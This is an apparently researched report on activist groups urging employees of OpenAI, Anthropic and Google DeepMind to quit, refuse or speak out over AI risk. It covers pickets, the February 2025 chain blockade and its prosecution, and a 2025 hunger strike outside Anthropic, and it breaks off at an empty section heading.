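# Outside activist campaigns urging frontier AI lab employees to quit or refuse

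## The groups, what they ask of staff, and how an appeal could work

Since 2023, activists have protested outside the offices of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Many want development to stop, at least temporarily, because they think AI that outperforms people could lead to human extinction. Others object mainly to military contracts or to the companies' politics. The activists usually address their demands to governments and chief executives, but some have also appealed directly to lab employees.

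Three labs come up repeatedly. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also in San Francisco and makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, based in London, is Google's AI research arm and makes Gemini.

One reason to target staff is that sought-after researchers are scarce. A small group can command extraordinary pay and choose among employers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and labs find keeping them almost as hard as hiring them. But not every departure necessarily hurts a lab. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner, a research scientist who quit over the company's military work, guessed that Google would not care if a hundred random research engineers left, but that losing ten stars, or even one, might matter. Turner made this guess while planning a campaign, but with inside knowledge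 of the company.

The other reason is that many staff already share the protesters' fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend), put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In July 2026 employees of several labs published a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signatures at 1,224. The letter stops short of asking any company to slow down now, as Fortune (2026) noted.

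### The groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the four main groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the name was inspired by an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI has since become a network of national groups. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, runs the separate organization PauseAI US, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British group. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives its aim as a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group hopes to achieve this through a treaty or through pressure on the few companies that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The PauseAI code of conduct requires protesters to be nonviolent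 and obey the law.

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement with that last rule. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI. In February 2024 No AGI, a group Kirchner ran, organized a protest at OpenAI with Elmore. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported that the groups' aims already differed, because No AGI, unlike PauseAI, could not accept AGI even if someone showed it to be safe.

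The break came over tactics. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted direct action, meaning protest that physically obstructs its target. PauseAI US later said, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that its leaders would not let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or block people from leaving. Goldman quotes Elmore as saying, "I kicked them out."

Reichstadter and Kirchner launched Stop AI in 2024. The group's written proposal calls on governments to shut down general-purpose AI, destroy existing models at or above the level of GPT-4, and ban their development permanently. The group uses lawbreaking as a tactic and promises never to turn violent. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one organizer said the plan was to block the gate, get arrested, come back, and eventually argue in court that the offence prevented a greater harm. Neither founder is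 still in the group. Stop AI says it removed both in 2025, while UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. Kirchner's departure followed an alleged assault on a colleague and fears that he would attack lab staff.

Stop the AI Race is newer and its demand is narrower. Michaël Trazzi, an interviewer and filmmaker who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, has announced its marches, including the one on Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI on 21 March 2026. The group wants a conditional pause, in which each lab promises to stop developing more capable models if the other major labs also stop. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, had no interest in a march against AI in general and joined because this demand was so precise. The group promised a nonviolent march on its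 event page (Stop The AI Race, 2026). People from PauseAI and QuitGPT also took part, so the groups are not clearly separate at marches.

QuitGPT began in early February 2026 as a consumer boycott. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers. According to Geo News (2026), the boycott was a response to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. The organizers told *Raving Against the Machine* that they would continue until OpenAI's executives stopped giving to Trump and to the industry's political funds, and refused to let the company's AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Cancelling a subscription is legal, so a boycott hardly raises the question that split PauseAI.

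Lab staff play little part in any of these programmes. Stop AI's proposal makes seven demands, all of governments. PauseAI's plan lists recruitment, protest, lobbying and public information. QuitGPT addresses customers and executives, and Stop the AI Race addresses chief executives. Activists appeal to staff elsewhere, in chants, chalk messages, speeches, and posts under their own names.

### Resign, refuse, speak, or press

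A protester who calls out to a lab employee may want that person to resign, refuse particular work, speak in public, or press the lab's leaders for a pause. People often conflate these requests, but someone who has resigned can no longer refuse an assignment or argue with a manager.

The bluntest request is to resign. Elmore (2025) wrote "Wake up and quit" in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, a post for effective altruists, whose charitable movement has supplied many of the labs' safety researchers. A 2023 post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, included a draft resignation email. In March 2026, QuitGPT protesters at OpenAI chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street.

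When Elmore was asked what would happen if effective altruists left the labs en masse, she answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs". She calls for resignations largely to free people to talk about the danger, since those who work at a lab, or hope to, keep quiet about it. Her appeal could therefore still succeed even if the labs carried on exactly as before.

Refusal means staying in the job but declining some of the work. In the discussion under the 2023 post, someone suggested that worried employees "Go on a strike" to demand that their lab give up capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and turn to alignment instead. A sceptic replied that strikers would lose their jobs; the proposer thought a media storm would protect them, and recommended a union. Some of the activists' own allies also criticise refusal. *Several promising software engineers have asked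 me* argues that declining capability work solves little, because most of the safety research done at labs "enables or excuses continued scaling". Some appeals are ambiguous between quitting and refusing. VentureBeat described the protesters of February 2024 as pleading with engineers to "quit their work on advanced AI systems", which an engineer could do by leaving the company or by changing teams.

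*Safety researchers should take public stance* asks only that researchers speak publicly. Several lab employees replied in the thread. One who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that voicing such views inside the company carried little social penalty. A Google DeepMind researcher declined the request because they thought a ban was politically out of reach, and expected that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce their influence inside the lab. They would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees were willing to say "shut everyone down, including us". A critic replied that even 12 respected people at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say. The July 2026 letter drew far more than 50 signatures, but for a much weaker statement, so it doesn't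 settle the argument.

Some appeals also press the labs' leaders. Trazzi's statement outside DeepMind, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, called on "management, directors and employees" to do everything in their power to stop the race. Stop the AI Race later directed its demand at chief executives: "every CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development" on condition that the others do too (SFist, 2026). Staff resignations would not meet that demand, and chief executives could meet it without any. In September 2026 the group made a more specific request of staff. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) invited them to join a march and help ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause in the city.

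### How an appeal could work

Most people picture protesters persuading employees outside the office, where someone walking past reads a sign or stops to talk, and reconsiders. But employees may learn nothing new from the sign. According to PauseAI, people in the labs tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to work on capabilities anyway. If so, a leaflet about extinction won't do much, and a protest has to appeal to employees' conscience or change their incentives.

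Social discomfort is one such incentive. In early 2024 Elmore said on The Inside View (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*) that AI safety activists and lab employees moved in the same circles, and asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating and going to parties together. Disapproval could hurt in a circle that small. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic in November 2025, Elmore posted "Sellout". *The moral critic of the AI industry* describes how the post affected one onlooker, who had until then felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's decision. That account covers only an onlooker's reaction, however, and Carlsmith had already decided to join Anthropic.

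A campaign could also make recruitment harder, even if it persuades no current employees. An engineer might read that joining a lab would be a grave mistake and take a job elsewhere. Because the labs hire from the same small pool, a modest loss of willing candidates might hurt more than it would in an ordinary industry. The loss would also be very hard to see, since there would be no resignations to count.

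Finally, an appeal could work by strengthening staff who already want change but lack backing. *You should come to the AI protest* makes this case for the July 2026 march, arguing that louder demand from outside gets insiders the resources they need. An employee who proposes a conditional pause may also sound more reasonable when protesters outside are asking for a permanent ban. Scholars of social movements call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates a radical flank effect, and they have found that it can increase or decrease that support.

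### How it could backfire

The most obvious danger is that an appeal makes staff defensive. One reader of the 2023 post compared it to a preacher telling an atheist "you already know Jesus is God". Such appeals assume that the listener secretly agrees and is lying about it. That assumption is often false, and it irritates people even when it is true. Elmore's post met similar resistance. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that its advice was overstated and probably harmful if taken literally. Readers gave his reply a score of 52 and the post a score of 2. These forum readers were not a sample of lab staff, but they belonged to the community she was trying to reach.

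A security response could stop staff and activists from talking at all. After callers told police in November 2025 that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices, the company told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Employees who went through that have good reason to avoid all protesters, including those who had nothing to do with the threat.

Guilt by association does similar damage. PauseAI and Stop AI have confusingly similar names. When a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, both groups had to explain that the suspect was never a member. Elmore said her group was being "smeared" by the connection. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. If committed activists feel that way, an employee who half agrees with them might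 well keep quiet about it.

An appeal could also backfire by persuading the most worried employees to resign. Their replacements may be nearly as good at the work but care much less about the risk, and the lab would have lost the people most likely to object later. Even a reader who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% raised this objection to *Do you work at an AI lab?* Elmore replied that she expected neither the departures nor the replacements to have much effect on the labs. She may be right about a typical safety hire. That is harder to believe of the few people Turner had in mind, though their departure would also put the most pressure on a lab. Both the objection and the case for resigning depend on how much a given person matters inside the lab, which outsiders can't easily judge.

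### Judging a campaign

Anyone trying to judge one of these campaigns needs to know what it asked staff to do, what staff are on record as doing, who made that record, and what nobody measured. QuitGPT's protest in March 2026 shows how little evidence there may be. The protest clearly asked staff to quit. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* mentions a handful of people, whom the reporter assumed to be employees, going in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact". Nobody asked them what they thought, and they may have been hostile, embarrassed, sympathetic or in a hurry.

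Much of the record comes from organizers, who have reason to overstate their support, so it matters who reported a claim. Platformer reported organizers' estimate of up to 500 people at a London march in February 2026. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 in its press release for what appears to be the same march. Claims that employees were privately supportive are much harder to check than crowd size, and should carry little weight unless an employee confirms them.

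A resignation in the weeks after a protest is weak evidence that the protest caused it, because top researchers often move between labs and some will leave in that period whether or not they noticed the protest. The evidence is much stronger if the departing employee names the protest as a reason, or if a colleague heard them give that reason at the time.

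## Pickets and blockades at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

### PauseAI's pickets

PauseAI began picketing AI companies in May 2023, the month Meindertsma founded it. Its list of past protests includes pickets outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May, OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. Goldman calls the Brussels protest the group's first, so perhaps the other two began as local efforts that the group later counted as its own. The list gives no crowd sizes, but at least one early British protest had only two participants. Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports that Joseph Miller, who now leads the British group, and Alistair Stewart staged it in London's Knowledge Quarter.

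After that first week, PauseAI mostly protested away from company offices. Its list has fourteen protests for 2023, and only the three in May have a company as the location. Others took place in Parliament Square, at the UN building in New York and at Bletchley Park, which hosted an international AI summit that November. These locations make sense for a group that wants a treaty, but few lab employees can have met a PauseAI protester that year.

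The picket at OpenAI on 12 February 2024 was much better placed to reach employees, because it took place on a Monday evening as they were leaving work. VentureBeat counted dozens of protesters. They were there because OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses of its models from its usage policy in January. Within days of that change, news came out that the company had taken on the Pentagon as a client. In the event description, the organizers demanded that OpenAI drop the Pentagon and take no military clients. Elmore told VentureBeat that she would be "so happy" if the company did so, though her group's main goal was still an indefinite global pause.

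The protesters made one demand of the company, about its Pentagon contract, and another of its engineers, whom they begged to quit their work on advanced AI. An engineer who agreed with them about the contract could have complained to a manager and stayed. Quitting would have done little about the contract unless many others quit too.

Nothing physically stopped an engineer from ignoring both. PauseAI US, the main organizer, later described its rules for such events in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The group consults the authorities and building security beforehand. Organizers check every sign and reject any with words or images that someone could read as violent, such as blood, and one volunteer is assigned to keep the sidewalk clear. VentureBeat interviewed Elmore and Kirchner at the picket but quoted no employee, so it is unknown how the people walking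 out reacted.

PauseAI picketed OpenAI again in May 2024 with about a dozen people, some carrying signs that told engineers to quit. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned that same month, though the timing alone does not establish a link to the picket.

By its protest at Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025, PauseAI was asking for much less. The complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in March. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had signed commitments to test its models rigorously and to be open about which outsiders, including governments, took part. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the company released the model without any testing report, published a thin one about a month later, and then added a mention of "external testers" without naming them. When Fortune asked whether any government had been involved, Google would not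 answer.

PauseAI demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the agencies and outside testers involved in each release. The group called the protest its biggest yet. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025) had predicted that more than 100 people would attend. Ella Hughes, who organized the protest, told the Islington Tribune that the protesters wanted to give "a big reminder that people are paying attention".

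The protesters addressed all three demands to the company rather than its staff, but a DeepMind employee may still have found them easier to support than a sign saying "quit". Someone who thinks Google should keep a promise it has already made can say so in a meeting without opposing the company's whole line of work. No employee is publicly known to have done so. The visible response came from politicians two months later, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused the company of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers may have signed because of the picket, or because the complaint was a good one and PauseAI asked them.

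### Chains on the doors

Stop AI's founders had left PauseAI because they wanted to do more than protest beside the door. From October 2024 to February 2025, they and a few others repeatedly blocked entrances at OpenAI. In the first blockades, they sat at the gates of an office OpenAI shared. One organizer believed they weren't trespassing because the gates opened directly onto the public sidewalk. At that stage, the police would take protesters away and soon release them. It is unclear whether employees had to step over anyone in those weeks or used another entrance.

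The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, then he and others sat down in front of the door. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, a press release based on the trial evidence, OpenAI called 911, and officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, the police cited them and cut the chain.

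The people police detained included Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Kirchner, who had addressed the crowd through a bullhorn, became the third defendant in the criminal case.

The blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, according to KQED, the local public broadcaster. There were probably few or no staff to stop, which matters when judging the blockade as an appeal to them. However, *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the police told the protesters to let employees into the building, so perhaps a few people had come in to work. KQED's version is safer to rely on because it had a reporter at the scene, while ynet was summarizing foreign coverage eighteen months later.

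Kirchner said that day that the protesters were blocking the door instead of picketing beside it because a company trying to build something it admits could kill everyone "should not exist". They would therefore use their own bodies to try to stop it from building AGI. The blockade itself could not have stopped that work, because a chain on the lobby door does not affect the data centres where a lab trains its models, and on a Saturday it barely inconveniences the engineers.

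Before fastening the chain, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. He later judged the blockades by the attention they drew, telling KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world" and had led to a subpoena for Altman. By that standard, an arrest was useful because it could lead to a trial, which would be news. When someone warned the organizers that OpenAI might seek damages, one replied that a lawsuit might be a serious personal risk but also a great opportunity to present their case in public.

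Besides publicity, some of the activists hoped to win the legal freedom to keep blocking the doors. They thought they might get it if a jury accepted that the blockades prevented a greater harm. A former appellate law clerk told them early on that this was unlikely. An acquittal in a trial court generally doesn't bind later courts, and even a binding precedent against convicting them would not necessarily stop the police or OpenAI from removing them.

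### The subpoena and the stay-away order

The three defendants readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and went to court to raise awareness. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time that "a jury of normal people" had to consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

In early November 2025 a member of the defence team walked onto the stage of a San Francisco theatre, where Altman was in conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. Reichstadter thought Altman would have to admit to "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. At a preliminary hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. (KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) mistakenly treated the hearing as the opening of the trial.) Kirchner, who had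 gone missing, did not appear, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest.

A judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December he announced on X that he would keep protesting there. The next day police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly breaking the order, and the county jail held him without bond. The trial, due to start that Friday, was moved to 29 January 2026.

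The trial started later than that, with one defendant. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes Kaufmyn's press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before her first appearance. About 20 Stop AI members came, most dressed in red. The group had gone to trial largely for the publicity, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn explained that the court had given her only a few days' notice, and said she thought many more people were watching online.

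A judge had already quashed the subpoena in December, so Altman did not have to testify. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, hoped to issue it again if the court allowed the necessity defence.

### The necessity defence

This defence excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Defendants generally have to show that the harm was imminent and that they had no adequate lawful way to prevent it. Both conditions were difficult for Kaufmyn to meet. She had told reporters that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which is an alarming timeline but a long one for a legal emergency. The police had also offered to let her protest lawfully on the sidewalk a few feet away. She could have answered that people had been picketing since 2023 and that the labs had only sped up. But then she would also have had to explain how locking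 a closed office would prevent extinction when a picket could not.

California courts have been unreceptive to this kind of argument from activists. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a law firm's summary, describes an appeal by an animal-rights activist convicted after making a similar claim. The appeal court rejected the necessity defence but held that the activist should have been allowed to argue a mistake of law, meaning an honest belief that necessity made the trespass legal. That can matter for offences that require a specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn was charged with. However, the activist in the earlier case had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that the plan was lawful, and such evidence makes the belief credible.

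The jury at Kaufmyn's trial heard at least some of the case about AI risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, testified as an expert witness for the defence. ynet reports that Kaufmyn did not really deny what she had done and argued that she was trying to prevent a greater danger, but that the jurors weren't persuaded this fear justified breaking the law. It is less clear whether the judge, Michael Begert, formally instructed them on necessity. If he didn't, we can infer little from the verdict about what the jurors think of the extinction argument, since they would have had to convict even if they believed it.

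### Verdict and sentence

The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last two charges concerned a group of people sitting in front of a door. Begert then dismissed the first count over free speech concerns, according to Mishaan in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

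Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, less than the 30 she had guessed she might get and the maximum of a year. She had to serve seven, because each day inside earned two days' credit. She also had to pay fines and fees or work them off with 128 hours of community service. Another condition, which Mishaan planned to challenge, required her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jury had convicted her on every count after hearing Russell, and that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans".

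She began the sentence on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. But Reichstadter had been in a San Francisco jail the previous December, so the claim is true only if it means serving a sentence after a conviction.

The status of the charges against the other two, Kirchner and Reichstadter, is less clear. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and at the press conference she pleaded with him through the livestream camera to get in touch. There was a warrant out for him, and his case presumably could not go ahead in his absence. Reichstadter was out of jail by then and spoke beside Kaufmyn at City Hall. Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with Stop AI, although the group had said in April that it removed him in 2025. It also called Kaufmyn the first member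 to stand trial in San Francisco, so he had not had a trial there before hers. It is unclear whether the charges against him have been resolved, or how.

### Picketing and blocking as appeals to staff

Employees can walk past a picket, which makes it a weak way to interrupt work, but those who stop to read the signs, argue or take a leaflet have chosen to listen. A chained door keeps employees from their desks whatever they think of the protesters. They will probably talk about when the police will arrive, and the blockade doesn't require them to decide anything about their jobs.

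PauseAI US drew the line in roughly this place. It had refused to let Stop AI's future founders block people from leaving, and its statement gives the group's purpose at a lab as delivering "a moral message, never a threat". Blocking the way out is worse than blocking the way in, because someone trapped in a building has good reason to be frightened, even if the people outside are gentle. There is no sign that anyone was trapped on 22 February. Even so, when District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the successful prosecution, she said that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", which is strong language for a locked door on a closed office.

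Defenders of the blockade mostly argue that the danger justified it. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit Evitable is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, told the crowd at City Hall that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Writing for a human rights group, Khan (2026) condemned the sentence in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* and noted that supporters were calling Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and a founder of the institute that is PauseAI's largest funder, contrasted a 69-year-old in jail for nonviolent protest with chief executives who remain free while saying their products might cause extinction. Even someone who accepts these arguments could doubt that a blockade would change an engineer's mind.

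In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Holdo (2026) argues that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt, not merely a right to protest. He draws on the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who holds that disruption works by forcing people to confront their "motivated ignorance", the things they would rather not know. If lab employees avoid thinking about what they are building, a blockade might make them confront it, because a locked door is harder to ignore than a picket or a leaflet.

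However, as PauseAI itself accepts, many lab employees don't seem to be ignorant of the risks, willfully or otherwise. An engineer who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% learns nothing new from a chained door. It might still make the engineer feel ashamed or sense that the public is angry, but so might a few hundred people on the sidewalk. Hayward's idea fits the general public better, which is also the audience Reichstadter had in mind when he talked about attention.

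Kirchner of Stop AI invited "everyone who thinks that what they're doing is not OK" to join the blockade. An OpenAI engineer could in principle have accepted, but he made the offer outside an empty office, so it hardly tested whether staff would respond. The February 2024 picket, timed for the end of a working day, gave far more employees a chance to respond, though there is no evidence that any of them resigned or refused work as a result.

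The activists also lost access to employees because of the blockades. PauseAI can still return to OpenAI's door, but the court barred Reichstadter from the premises, and Kaufmyn must now stay 20 yards away, which makes it difficult to talk to people on their way in to work. In April 2026, Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that Stop AI was still concentrating on protests at lab headquarters. By the time of the sentence, Kaufmyn was describing a move to City Hall and hoped to win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, an old acquaintance. She said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

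## The hunger strike outside Anthropic, September 2025

Six months after he chained OpenAI's doors shut, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. This time he did not block employees from entering. He set up a folding chair near an entrance, with a chalkboard showing how long he had gone without food.

### Thirty days on Howard Street

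The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* dates the start of Reichstadter's strike to 1 September, after a last meal on 31 August. UnHerd also gives 1 September. Other reports imply that he started a day later. SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counted 9 September as his eighth day, which would make 2 September the first. These reports probably counted completed days, whereas his chalkboard started at "Day 1", so 1 September is the better date. It was Labor Day, so most staff probably first saw him on the 2nd.

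He was 45, according to reporters who interviewed him, and had run a jewelry business in Florida. In 2022 he had fasted for about two weeks outside the office of Miami-Dade's mayor over climate change, and he told Business Insider (*The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes*, 2025) that he had felt able to keep going. Anyone at Anthropic who looked him up would have had reason to think he was serious.

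During the strike he took only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He updated the number on the chalkboard and talked to reporters and supporters. By the eighth day he was sitting hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat. On the ninth he told Wilkins he was "holding up okay" (*Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, joined him one Friday and said she might begin her own fast. He also coached one of the hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind in London over a video call. The London fast had begun days after his, and he said nobody had coordinated the two.

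It is safer to treat the strike as Reichstadter's own than as a Stop AI action, because he had apparently left the group in August. Some coverage linked the strike to Stop AI, including Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, which said Reichstadter was taking part as a member.

He stopped after 30 days without getting what he had asked for. In his closing statement, which UnHerd quotes, he denounced a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and the "corrupt and inept governments" protecting it. This was much harsher than his writing at the start, which addressed Anthropic's staff as people who could still do the right thing. The accusation of conspiracy might have put off employees who had been wavering.

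### What he asked of staff

Reichstadter published his main statement on X on 3 September, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. In it, he called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees to immediately stop their reckless actions" and to work to repair the harm already done. He also asked them to do everything in their power to stop the race to more powerful general AI, and to make sure the public knew how dangerous it was.

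He made the same demands of everyone at the company, although their powers differ widely. Amodei could order a halt to training, and the board could press for one. An engineer can only withhold their own work, by resigning or by refusing to work on more capable models. The statement doesn't say which, and it never uses the word "quit". It also doesn't say whether a safety researcher or an accountant is acting recklessly too.

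The other demands are hardly clearer. It is hard to know how a single employee would repair the harm AI has done. Doing everything in one's power to stop the race could mean resigning in public or staying and arguing with managers. Warning the public is the easiest demand to act on, since an employee could write a post or sign a letter without quitting. Reichstadter asked the same of everyone who understands the risk, urging them to "speak the truth with courage".

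Reichstadter gave one reason why a single engineer might matter. He told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that the breakthrough that leads to AGI might be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers right now". If that is true, that engineer's refusal could delay AGI, but probably not by much, because thousands of other engineers are looking for the same breakthrough, as Reichstadter pointed out in the same interview.

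Reichstadter's statement also sets no condition about what OpenAI or Google does; he tells Anthropic's people to stop immediately. The San Francisco Standard, however, reported that he, like the London strikers, wanted a halt if other companies paused too. Under midian182's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, a news report on the strikes, a reader asked whether the other companies would stop if Anthropic did.

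Reichstadter had a partial answer. He wanted Anthropic to use its resources to end the race through international negotiations, and he favoured a global agreement to prohibit advanced AI, but he didn't think Anthropic should keep building while it waited for one. His position is coherent but hard for an employee to argue inside the company. Someone who proposes a conditional pause can say that Anthropic would lose nothing to its competitors, while an employee who took up Reichstadter's demand would have to defend falling behind them, possibly permanently.

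### The letter to Amodei

In his letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Reichstadter asked him to stop developing the technology and do everything he could to stop the race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt entitled to put society in danger. Reichstadter told Wilkins, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation."

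Accounts differ on how and when Reichstadter delivered the letter. Business Insider reported that he took it to Amodei's desk on the first day. The San Francisco Standard, in a more detailed account, reported that he gave it to the security guard in the lobby that day. Zhou dates the delivery to 2 September, when the office would have reopened after the holiday. All three accounts come from Reichstadter, and none establishes that Amodei read the letter.

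Two weeks into the strike, Reichstadter was saying that he would continue until Amodei agreed to see him, so an hour of the chief executive's time might have been enough to end it. Anthropic may have worried that a meeting would encourage other people to starve themselves outside its office.

### How Anthropic and its staff responded

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei is known to have replied. The company did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment, and about two weeks into the strike The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had made no public response. In February 2026, UnHerd wrote that Anthropic had not responded. A private reply is possible but unlikely, because Reichstadter had promised to stop if he got a meeting, and he continued for another two weeks before ending the strike with an angry statement.

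None of these reporters quotes an Anthropic employee, describes one stopping to talk or leaving a note, or mentions a supportive post or an internal message about the strike. The only people from the building in the coverage are the lobby guard, whom Reichstadter mentioned, and a construction worker who, according to SFGATE, gave him a bottle of water. They may not have worked for Anthropic.

This silence doesn't show that staff were indifferent. Reporters visited for an afternoon or telephoned, so they could easily have missed a conversation on the sidewalk. Employees may also have discussed the strike privately among themselves. But these possible conversations aren't evidence that the campaign succeeded. As for the larger demand, Futurism wrote in March 2026 that the strike had failed to pause the development of Claude.

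### Why choose the lab that worries most?

Reichstadter held the strike outside Anthropic even though it has a reputation as the most safety-conscious of the big labs. He thought its leaders' concern about AI made things worse. He said the company was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", and Amodei had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anthropic had also just raised about $13 billion, and Reichstadter saw no sign of its leaders' fear in the way the company was growing.

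A commenter on his LessWrong statement offered more tactical reasons for choosing Anthropic. Stop AI's blockades had already caused trouble at OpenAI, which would probably have removed him sooner. Amodei had often spoken about the dangers of AI, so mistreating a hunger striker would make him look inconsistent. The commenter also thought Anthropic's leadership was much more likely to meet with him than OpenAI's.

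The commenter mainly argued that a starving man at the entrance should cause more internal debate at Anthropic, where many employees care about safety, than at a company where fewer do. As a precedent, the commenter cited SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, and believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic's position had been safety-conscious employees and Amazon, a major investor. That is an outsider's impression, and even if it is right, the comparison favors Reichstadter, because employees who want their company to support a bill are asking for a change of policy, while he wanted Anthropic to give up its main business.

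The commenter also expected an especially heated debate if security threw Reichstadter out, but there is no report that anyone did. By leaving him alone, Anthropic avoided the incident most likely to make its employees take sides.

A natural objection to protesting at Anthropic is that its employees least need convincing that AI is dangerous. Many took the job because they were already worried about AI, and they have presumably heard the case for stopping and decided to work there anyway.

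This reply is only half right, because an appeal like this could trouble the consciences only of people who already accept that AI is dangerous. An engineer who thinks extinction is science fiction will just think Reichstadter is mistaken. But if a worried engineer stays because they think other labs would do the same work less carefully, Reichstadter needed to answer that belief, and he barely did so in his statement. He had chosen a promising audience, but a conditional demand would have suited it better.

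### How a hunger strike works on the conscience

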